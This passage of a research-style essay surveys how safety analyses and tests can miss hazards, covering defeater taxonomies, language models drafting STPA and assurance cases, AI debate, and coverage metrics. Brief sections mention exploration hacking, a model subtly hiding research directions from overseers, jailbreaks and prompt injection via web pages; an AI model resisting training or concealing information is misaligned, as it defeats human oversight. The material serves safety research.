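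A team could therefore complete all 150 subcases and still miss the roadworks. The published case study, on Wayve's driving system, presents three of the framework's 15 worksheets and doesn't test whether the framework helps people find missing hazards.

### A checklist of doubts

Reviewers can look for defeaters in the argument instead of trying to extend the list of hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. They also held two workshops at which outside experts and defence staff looked for defeaters in the templates. Giving participants the task of finding faults helps against confirmation bias, but the results still depend on who takes part.

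*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* tries to make the search more systematic. Its four authors searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments published together with their defeaters, and added arguments from their own work on small drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently labelled each defeater and then agreed on seven categories, which they illustrate with drones:

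- **Logical fallacies:** the battery has never had a fault, so it must be healthy.
- **Context:** the wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery.
- **Validity of evidence:** the data used to train a wind model didn't include the wind patterns around tall buildings.
- **Requirements:** nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system.
- **Structure:** the transmitter has no backup.
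- **Adversaries:** somebody deliberately jams the radio link.
- **Uncertainty:** known gaps in knowledge, randomness, and "unknown unknowns".

Reviewers can go through these categories for every claim in an assurance case and try to add an exception that begins with "unless". One claim might be that the shuttle detects pedestrians at 40 metres. A reviewer considering the evidence category could add "unless they are children, because every test used an adult-sized dummy", a gap that the hazard log would not show.

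Some categories help more than others. The example for unknown unknowns is that "an unforeseen phenomenon" causes the drone to misidentify obstacles. This could be true of any system and doesn't suggest where to look, much like the placeholder "something missing here" in Assurance 2.0. The adversarial category has only one subtype, malicious intent, though the paper cites more detailed taxonomies of attacks. One subtype may be enough for a drone's radio link, but most of the threat models for the coding agent would fall into this category, and AI developers' threat lists divide it much further.

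The sample also limits which doubts the taxonomy covers. The researchers excluded many of the papers they found because these contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters. The categories therefore come from doubts that somebody had already published. The researchers acknowledge that the taxonomy may miss new risks, and that reviewers who follow its categories too closely may become less creative.

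They leave user studies to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the taxonomy helps. One way to test it would be to remove some known hazards and side-claims from a finished safety case and give the case to two groups of reviewers, only one of which has the taxonomy. The experimenters would know what was missing, so they could measure the share of omissions each group found. The comparisons of STPA and FMEA could not measure this.

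## Case analyses written by language models and how they are checked

Much of the work in these methods is filling in table cells. The analysis of a small system with 20 control actions can require listing 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them, as Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to fill in the cells. They have also asked models to draft safety arguments, propose defeaters and review finished assurance cases.

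The first attempts, in 2023, used ChatGPT. Diemert and Weber got mixed results on hazard analysis. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues applied STPA to an emergency braking system and to electricity demand management, and concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention. Later studies are larger and use better models, but most still measure the quality of the entries without checking whether any are missing.

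### Listing hazards

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini) the same diagram of pipes and instruments. Each model produced a full HAZOP worksheet, which the researchers compared with one written by experts. All four had F1 scores above 86% for similarity. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's worksheet that matches the experts', with recall, the share of the experts' worksheet that the model reproduces.

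But only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid. A worksheet can closely resemble an expert's and still be wrong, since "the valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" differ by one word. The similarity score is therefore a poor measure of whether an engineer could use the worksheet.

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real automotive projects and tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case, a car produces unintended drive force. The model receives the scenario (the road, the speeds, who is nearby) and describes the hazardous event and the people at risk. It then rates how severe the harm would be, how often such situations arise, and how well the driver could control the car. A table in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 converts these ratings into a safety integrity level, which determines how strict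 the later engineering must be.

The models were poor at assigning integrity levels. Their best F1 score, averaged so that rare levels count as much as common ones, was 0.261. A crude set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first increased the share of cases wrongly placed below the lowest integrity level, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41.0% across all nine models.

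The models' descriptions nearly always identified the people at risk, but their best score for matching the expert's chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the expert wrote that the car was going downhill and hit a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car was on a straight urban road, and didn't give the distance. Wu and colleagues count this as omitted context. However, the scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model may never have had information about the slope.

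SAFARI gives the model the scenario, so it can't show whether the model would have identified that scenario unprompted. In the shuttle example, the equivalent would be telling the model about the roadworks and asking how dangerous they are.

### Filling in STPA tables

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from the official STPA handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards. They asked the model for 50 unsafe control actions. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. The researchers didn't measure how many unsafe control actions it missed.

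They also asked for 50 scenarios leading to a hazard, and the annotators accepted 49 as correct and useful. However, 22 of the 50 were about hazards from other systems, which the prompt had included in its list. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper's definition of "incorrect" includes scenarios that don't pertain to the system. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, the success rate falls from 98% to 54%.

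Software can prevent a model from skipping parts of the analysis table. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and error type. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. They call this "completeness by construction", which is accurate for the slots, but the model also writes the control structure from which the tool creates them. If the model leaves out a second agent working in the same repository, for example, the tool creates no slots for that agent and the table still looks full.

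One test had the tool analyse itself. A pair of Claude models recovered 18 of 21 principles for good analysis, while a weaker pair recovered 12. Recall figures like these are rarely reported, but the list of 21 principles came from the same kind of analysis by the same tool, and a program counted a principle as recovered if certain phrases appeared in the text.

Other studies suggest that models do better with a checklist. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, found models effective at working through a list of ways a control action can go wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, expects a systematic method to let models do a larger share of the analysis. But when Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini do STPA on their own,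 neither model followed up on its earlier answers or considered the system as a whole, even though STPA is meant to find hazards that arise between components.

### Drafting, challenging and reviewing arguments

Most work on drafting starts from a pattern, which is an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Odu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to fill in these patterns, and turned the method into an online tool, *SmartGSN* (2024). In a 2025 comparison, they found the drafts relatively good but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention. A pattern that argues over "each identified hazard" produces a tidy argument from whatever hazards the user supplies, so a good draft can hide the same gap as the infusion pump's safety case.

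Models can also produce defeaters in large numbers. Gohar and Lutz (2024) report in *CoDefeater* that models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones for two systems. Judging the quality of defeaters is harder. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 171 defeaters that Viger and colleagues had generated for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

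The experts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest value is partly due to how kappa is calculated, because both experts gave most of those defeaters the top score and would often have agreed by chance. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier that predicted the experts' scores with an average F1 of 0.84. It may save reviewers some time, but it doesn't check whether the doubt is true of the system. Its "completeness" measure only records whether a defeater has all three parts.

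*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of language models reviewing whole arguments. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed four assurance cases in GSN, for driving software, a lane management system, an infusion pump and a messaging server. Each model applied four review criteria to each case with three kinds of prompt, and repeated each review five times, which gave 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

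Some reviews were helpful. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the pump's claim "overinfusion is mitigated" as unsupported and suggested evidence to add. But all four models sometimes referred to things that weren't in the assurance case. Their ratings of the cases also agreed only about as much as expected by chance, with Fleiss' kappa (which measures agreement among more than two raters) between −0.16 and 0.15.

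Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of each case's defects, so they couldn't calculate recall. They did know that two of the cases contained duplicate identifiers, and the models sometimes failed to list them all, even when the prompt asked for them. It makes sense to leave such checks to ordinary software, since a short script could find every duplicate.

Most of these studies used models that are now old, and current ones may well make fewer errors. But better models won't make it possible to measure how much an analysis misses, because nobody has a complete list of situations to compare it with.

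### Why matching the experts' list is not completeness

Suppose experts list 30 hazards for the shuttle and a model lists 40, of which 27 match. The model's recall is 27 out of 30, or 90%, and its precision is 27 out of 40, or about 68%. If someone then checks the model's 13 extra entries and finds that five are real hazards, there are at least 35 hazards, of which the model found 32 and the experts 30. Scoring the model against the experts' list made it look worse than the experts, even though it had found more hazards.

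None of these numbers change if both lists omit roadworks that send traffic into the shuttle's lane. Recall against a human list measures how much of that list a model reproduces, so it cannot show what the list leaves out.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify which hazards could lead to which losses, and compared its answers for 75 pairs from five systems with those in the handbook by the method's inventors. GPT-4o found every link in the handbook (100% recall), but for a radiation therapy machine, only half the links it gave were in the handbook (50% precision). Some of the supposed errors were clearly correct links that the handbook had missed, such as the one between unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient and physical injury of a patient or non-patient.

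That handbook is public, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have been trained on it. High recall on a published example may then reflect only memorization of the answer.

### When a second model omits the same things

Developers could ask a second model to look for whatever the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether the two models tend to miss the same things. If each model misses a given hazard with probability *p*, and the correlation between their omissions is *r*, both miss it with probability

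*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 20%, this gives:

| Correlation between omissions | Both models miss the hazard | Share of the first model's omissions that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.77 | 16% | 18% |

The last row uses a figure from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. For human forecasters, it cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

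This probably overstates the difference. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation comes from the questions themselves. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from earlier research, presumably on different questions. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for omitted hazards, so the table only illustrates how much correlation matters.

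*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the general concern with a different kind of test. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They do so more often if they come from the same developer, share an architecture, or are both accurate. This is a problem for developers who plan to combine the best available models, because those models may make the most similar errors.

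The near-zero agreement in the GSN study is consistent with this, because two reviewers can give an argument different scores while both overlook the same missing hazard. Differences in wording can also make two analyses look more independent than they are. Tetteh and colleagues' tool at first reported 100% disagreement because the models used different names for the same controllers. Even an improved version, which compared words, had a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than one that compared meanings. If a developer used such a tool to count the overlap between two hazard lists, the capture-recapture estimate would be far too high.

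### Ways to check a model's analysis

A developer can translate the list of cases into logic and have a solver look for gaps. This catches combinations of known variables that the list leaves out, but the translation may be wrong. Suppose the list omits visibility of exactly 200 m, as in the earlier example, and a language model translates "below 200 m" as "at most 200 m". The solver then reports that the list is exhaustive, but the list that engineers will use still has the gap. As a safeguard, two people can translate the list separately and use the solver to search for a situation in which their formulas give different results. This won't help if both misread a sentence in the same way.

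Tracing each entry to a model of the system catches different errors. A program can check that every controller, action and hazard in the analysis is in the system model, and that the analysis includes every action in the model. This check would have flagged the satellite in the brake analysis if the hazard list had contained only the aircraft's own hazards. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, builds its hazard tool around this sort of structure because the output of a simple prompt such as "list hazards" is hard to trace to the inputs. The language model that wrote the analysis should not also produce the system model. For the coding agent, engineers could extract the list of tools from its configuration and the network connections from the machine it runs on. Tracing still can't reveal anything missing from the system model.

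People who know the system can write their own list, but they need to do it before they see the model's, or they will probably spend their time correcting its entries. The shuttle's drivers might mention the hospital's shift change, when staff hurry across the road. No document describes this, so no language model would know about it. Writing an independent list takes a lot of work, though, and it won't reveal hazards that people and models both overlook.

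A developer can measure how well a reviewer finds omissions by deleting known hazards from a finished analysis and counting how many the reviewer notices. None of the checks above measures this. If the developer deletes 20 hazards and the reviewer finds 15, the detection rate is 75%. If the reviewer also finds six genuine, previously unknown omissions, the estimated total of genuine omissions is 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8, so about two remain. With only 20 deleted hazards, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

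This estimate assumes that planted omissions are as hard to find as real ones, but they are probably easier, because somebody had to know about a hazard to delete it. The deletion may also leave traces, such as a gap in the numbering or a safeguard that no longer has a purpose. A careful developer would remove those traces, use an unpublished analysis that the model can't have memorised, and include an untouched copy to see how often the reviewer reports gaps that don't exist. Even with these flaws, planting omissions gives an estimate of the reviewer's recall, which the studies of defeaters and GSN reviews don't provide. It seems to be the most useful experiment to run next.

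The developer can also pay someone or train a model to find a case missing from the list. This opponent wins only by describing such a case concretely, and can draw on anything, including knowledge that isn't in any system model. If the list contains a vague item such as "user asks for something harmful", the list's author can say it already covered almost any attack. The opponent should therefore also win by describing a situation that an item covers in name but that its safeguard doesn't handle.

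If a strong, well-paid opponent finds no gaps, that is some evidence that the list is complete, but the evidence is weak if the opponent had only a day or is the same model that wrote the list. Planted omissions can help here too, since they show how often the opponent finds a known gap.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate makes this kind of opposition part of how developers train and supervise a model. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges who is right. In recursive debate, one debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a point small enough for the judge to decide directly. If each split produces ten subclaims, four levels of splitting produce 10,000 small points, but the judge has to examine only one.

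Debate works only if the opponent can find the flawed subclaim. Suppose debater A claims that the threat list for the coding agent is complete. A divides customers' tasks into 200 kinds and claims, for each kind, that the list covers every threat. Debater B has good reason to think there is a gap somewhere but can't tell which of the 200 subclaims is false. If only one is false and B must choose one to attack, B has a 199 in 200 chance of attacking a sound subclaim and losing.

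In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, a long argument contains a flaw that nobody can locate, so the judge can't distinguish it from a sound argument of the same length. Whoever made the argument may not know where the flaw is either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes the opponent's task:

1. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims.
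2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a point that the judge can decide.

Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. In the example, he could give each of the 200 subclaims a probability of 99.5%. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 37%, so Alice hasn't established her claim. To win, she has to show that a particular estimate is wrong in a particular direction, which is hard if she doesn't know where the flaw is.

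Bob's small doubts can also defeat a true claim. Suppose all 200 subclaims are true and Alice proves one of them beyond doubt. Bob's doubts about the other 199 still leave them with a combined probability of about 37%. The protocol therefore needs to assume that arguments are stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the verdict on the main claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires stability only for usefulness, not for safety. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a true one.

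The theory also assumes debaters who play about as well as possible, so a safety case that relies on it has to show that training produced such debaters. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, outlines a case of this kind. One part argues that the best strategies in the debate are honest, and another gives evidence that training has reached them. The second part fails if the model resists being changed by not trying certain behaviour during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Pfau says the field is still far from training methods that rule this out.

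He also worries that a model could give answers that are each reasonable while systematically hiding some direction of research. A hazard list could fail in the same way if every entry is correct but a whole area is missing, and reviewers who check one entry at a time would not notice the gap.

Debate seems well suited to attacking a claim of completeness. If the opponent knows about a gap in the list, it can settle the debate by describing the missing case, so there is no long argument to obfuscate. The practical risk is that a missing case for the coding agent may be a working attack. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the transcript of even an honest debate can disclose unwanted information, so developers may need to restrict who can read it.

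Debate is much less suited to confirming that a list is complete. If both debaters are copies of one model, a hazard missing from that model's knowledge will never come up, even if both are honest. The claim that nothing is missing is also very unstable, since one missing case in any branch makes it false. Prover-estimator debate would often fail to confirm such a claim even when it is true. A weaker claim, such as "fewer than 1% of the agent's tasks fall outside the list", would probably be more stable, because a small error about one kind of task changes the total only slightly. But the debaters would need evidence about how often each kind of task occurs.

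## Measuring how much of the situation space has been tested

Besides checking the analysis, developers can run the system in many situations and report the fraction of the situation space they have tested. The meaning of this fraction depends on its denominator, which might be the branches of a program, pairs of weather and road conditions, or the categories in a list of harmful requests. A situation missing from the analysis is also missing from the denominator, so tests can reach 100% coverage without including it.

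### Branches and conditions in code

For ordinary software, testers usually take the denominator from the program itself. A decision such as "if" has one branch for true and another for false, and branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test follows. Suppose the shuttle's software contains this rule:

*Slow down if a pedestrian is nearby, or if there is fog and the road is wet.*

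Two tests on a clear, dry day, one with a pedestrian and one without, together cover both branches. They would still pass if a programmer had typed "fog or a wet road" by mistake, because neither test involves fog or a wet road.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software, is stricter. For each condition, the tests must include two situations which show that the condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests do this for the shuttle's rule:

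| Pedestrian | Fog | Wet road | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Slow down |
| No | No | Yes | Keep speed |
| No | Yes | No | Keep speed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Slow down |

The first two tests differ only in the fog, the first and third only in the road surface, and the last two only in the pedestrian. In the second test, the wrong rule slows the shuttle down, which exposes the programmer's mistake. A rule with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but *n* + 1 tests are often enough for MC/DC.

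Both measures are good at finding code that the tests never ran, but they can't detect code that is missing from the program. If the program has no rule for ice, it has no branch for ice, so the tests can cover every branch and condition without including an icy road.

### Combinations of parameters

Testers can count inputs instead. Suppose the shuttle's developers describe each situation with ten parameters, such as weather, road surface and passenger load, and give each parameter four values. That makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test by driving each one.

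There are far fewer pairs. Two parameters can be chosen from ten in 45 ways, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs in all. Triples number 120 × 64 = 7,680. Each test contains 45 pairs at once, so 16 tests is the theoretical minimum for covering all 720, and a program that picks the tests cleverly needs about 30. Here is how those 30 tests score:

| Denominator | Total | Covered by the 30 tests |
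|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 720 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 7,680 | At most 47% |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

If two particular values cause a failure whatever the other eight parameters are, full pair coverage guarantees that at least one test will trigger it, though the test also needs a check for that failure. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example of a failure that occurred when an altitude setting was 0 metres and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Pair coverage catches this only if the testers chose a flow rate below 2.2 as one of their values. If they chose only 3, 5, 10 and 20 litres per minute, they could cover every pair and never trigger the failure.

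Testing all pairs of values does not guarantee finding failures that need three values, such as fog, a wet road and a full load. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which testing all pairs could have found between 50% and 97% of faults. Most software failures that researchers have traced seem to involve only a few factors, and six is about the most they have found. Covering every combination of six values would take at least 4,096 tests for the shuttle, which is feasible in a simulator. But the traced failures came from software with named settings, whereas a camera's input is an image, and two foggy mornings that share all ten parameter values can produce very different images.

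Testers can also measure which combinations of values their existing tests cover. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei did this in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* for 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had written the tests to check normal operation, fault scenarios and performance, without aiming to cover combinations. Even so, the tests included every possible pair of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, and at least three quarters of the possible pairs of values for about 98%. They covered practically none of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ possible configurations of all 82 variables.

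Coverage of pairs can be counted in more than one way. In an example with four yes/no variables and four tests, Kuhn and his co-authors find that the tests include all four value combinations for only two of the six pairs of variables, and report 33% coverage. The tests include at least half of the combinations for each of the other pairs, so counting combinations individually gives at least 67% coverage.

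*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of combinations left untested to help estimate the remaining risk. This share helps locate gaps in testing, but it isn't a probability, because some combinations occur every day and others almost never. Bounding the probability of failure requires tests that reflect actual use.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

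The car industry has a standard for hazards that occur when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, deals with gaps in the specification and with sensors or algorithms that don't perform well enough. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

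Suppose low sun reflects off a wet road and the shuttle's camera misses a cyclist. This scenario belongs to Area 3 until somebody thinks of it or sees it happen. If a test drive reveals it, it moves to Area 2. The developers then make the shuttle slow down in glare and repeat the test. If the change works, the scenario moves to Area 1.

Whose knowledge counts makes a difference here. For example, the Nimrod's crews knew about the fuel route that its safety case omitted.

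According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard requires developers to choose test methods that give "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", including both known and unknown scenarios. Developers can work through a list of the known hazardous scenarios in Area 2, but they have no such list for Area 3, so they cannot calculate what fraction of it they have tested. For Area 3, the standard therefore recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods, and the criterion is whether the remaining risk is acceptably low. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, similarly describes the goal for unknown unsafe scenarios as a sufficiently low likelihood of encountering one.

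The standard's worked example is an automatic emergency brake that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The standard bases the acceptable rate on human drivers, dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 300,000 collisions, this gives one collision per 2 million km. Developers then calculate how far they must drive to show that false braking is rarer than this.

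This gives Area 3 a measurable target without anyone having to list its contents, which is an advantage over a coverage percentage. But no amount of driving is widely accepted as sufficient, and for higher levels of automation the calculated distance can be impossible to drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the distance and found none that could fully replace road testing.

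The standard also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. The draft version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The exclusion is reasonable for carmakers because they have a separate standard for security. For the coding agent, it would leave out much of what the assurance case needs to cover, since the agent's main threat models include people who plant instructions in web pages. Attackers also look for a scenario that makes the system fail and then repeat it, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that the agent is safe against them.

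### Scenario coverage and automatic scenario generation

For driving tests, *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. It adds that exposing a vehicle to every possible event is usually impractical. The definition is a sensible aim, but nobody can compute a percentage of all possible hazards, so any actual coverage figure has to use a finite list instead.

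*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses 21 driving behaviours with the parameters of the operational design domain. Each combination is a family of scenarios with criteria for passing or failing. The paper suggests labelling a fleet's driving logs in the same way to see which behaviours the vehicles have performed and in what conditions, but leaves this for future work. It claims only that the resulting coverage measure could be one input to a coverage argument.

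A grid like this would help the shuttle's developers notice, for example, that nobody has tested right of way at a junction in heavy rain. However, each cell covers a huge number of situations. If one cell is "follow the lane in dry daylight", an ordinary trip is enough to tick it off. The same cell may include roadworks that send oncoming traffic into that lane, so it can be ticked off without anyone testing how the shuttle handles them.

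Other researchers generate difficult scenarios automatically. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists methods that sample parameters or combinations of vehicle features, and work aimed specifically at unknown unsafe scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write a scenario as structured text, including elements such as hidden objects, clutter or a narrow passage. A simulator runs the scenario, and the tool flags it as Area 3 if the vehicle's navigation software breaks a safety limit.

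The tool may find failures that the developers hadn't imagined, and it gives them a replay of each one to inspect. But it shouldn't label every failure "unknown", because a broken safety limit shows only that the scenario is hazardous. A tenth collision in a narrow passage, for example, tells developers little that is new. The tool also doesn't estimate the total number of failures, so if it finds 50, a developer can't tell whether five or 5,000 remain.

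### The rise and fall of neuron coverage

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because nearly the same code runs for every input and the behaviour depends on learned numbers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, a single random input reached 100% of the code. It proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. That single input covered less than 10% of the neurons.

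DeepXplore searched for inputs that activated neurons earlier tests had not activated and also made several similar networks disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. It found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker.

Researchers soon added variants. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, evaluate six measures, including a version of MC/DC. But the early successes didn't show that coverage had helped, because the tools were also searching for errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raises this objection and suggests that the results more likely came from the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

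Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea directly. They modified two standard attack methods so that the attacks would also raise neuron coverage by varying amounts. This produced 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks. They then compared each suite's coverage with three qualities that a good suite should have:

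| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In a study by Harel-Canada and colleagues, raising neuron coverage was more likely to make a test suite worse than to make it clearly better. The study counted successful adversarial attacks as defects, and the result might differ for ordinary errors. The researchers warn against using neuron coverage as a target, though they don't call it useless. The coverage figure also depends on an arbitrary threshold. In their example, the same activations in a six-neuron network give 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

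Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated to raise coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that they found the networks' quality didn't rise with coverage.

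The doubt about coverage also applies to ordinary software. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work by Inozemtseva and others that found a lack of correlation between code coverage and defect detection. A larger test suite tends to reach more code and find more bugs, so coverage can seem to predict bug detection when the number of tests explains both. High coverage is weak evidence that the tests would have found a fault, though low coverage is still a good reason to write more tests.

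No single measure has replaced neuron coverage. Surprise adequacy, proposed by Kim and colleagues, measures how unusual a test input is compared with the training data. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focus on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, want measures that don't depend on the network's structure, partly because developers retrain their networks so often. For language models, researchers have tried measures that use the network's internals but ignore most of its neurons.

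### Harmful prompts as a denominator

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure the coverage of tests that check whether a language model refuses harmful requests. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model 100 known harmful prompts and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally.
2. Find the 64 directions in which these states vary most, using a standard statistical method (principal component analysis).
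3. Run the test prompts and count how many of the 64 directions at least one of them activates strongly.

The third step gives the simplest of their six measures. Another measure, much like pair coverage for the shuttle, counts pairs of directions, of which there are 2,016.

One study compared its own six coverage measures with five neuron-level measures on three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using two sets of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic. Adding harmless prompts to a test suite raised the average of the neuron-level measures by about 22% on SorryBench and 43% on ORBench-Toxic, although the tests were no better at finding safety failures. The average of the study's own measures rose by less than 1% on SorryBench. Adding successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, raised that average by 18% on ORBench-Toxic, compared with 13%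 for the neuron-level measures.

This is a clear improvement on neuron coverage, but the individual figures need careful interpretation. On SorryBench, the simplest measure rose by 5.0% with added jailbreaks and by 5.2% with the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. For Qwen, plain harmful requests already covered 99% of the directions and essentially all the pairs, so a developer could report nearly full coverage without testing any jailbreaks. For the other two models, the same measures were around 50%. The fixed thresholds probably explain this difference, and Wei and colleagues offer a way to set them separately for each model.

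The denominator is a bigger problem for a safety argument, because the 64 directions come from the 100 prompts, which the developers choose to represent the harms they want to test. If they forget a kind of harm, it may have no direction of its own, and the tests can reach full coverage without it. The measure also ignores harmless prompts by design. This suits a chatbot that people ask for dangerous information, but the coding agent may delete a customer's sales records after an innocent request to "clean this up".

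Counting the categories tested is easier to understand. SorryBench divides harmful requests into 44 categories and ORBench-Toxic into 10, so testing one prompt per category gives 100% coverage with 44 prompts on SorryBench and 10 on ORBench-Toxic. These numbers reflect how each benchmark divides requests, not how many kinds of harm there are. The percentage also doesn't show how thoroughly testers examined each category.

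Wei and colleagues found that drawing 100 prompts from ten categories instead of two raised the average of their three measures of combinations by about 28%. The internal measure therefore picks up some of the differences in meaning that people see. But the categories and the harmful prompts come from the same kind of benchmark, so this result can't show that either includes the harms that matter.

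### Coverage-driven verification

Chip designers have long worked with systems that have far too many states to test. They developed coverage-driven verification, in which the list of things to count changes as testing goes on. Makers of automated vehicles took it over, and some engineers now propose it for training and testing language models. For the coding agent, it could go like this:

1. Choose some dimensions, such as five types of task, four levels of access and three sources of outside text. Crossing them gives 60 combinations, or "buckets".
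2. Generate many tests for each bucket and vary everything else at random.
3. Check every run automatically for harm, and record its bucket.
4. Direct more tests to buckets with few runs or many failures.
5. If a failure depends on something that no dimension describes, add a dimension.

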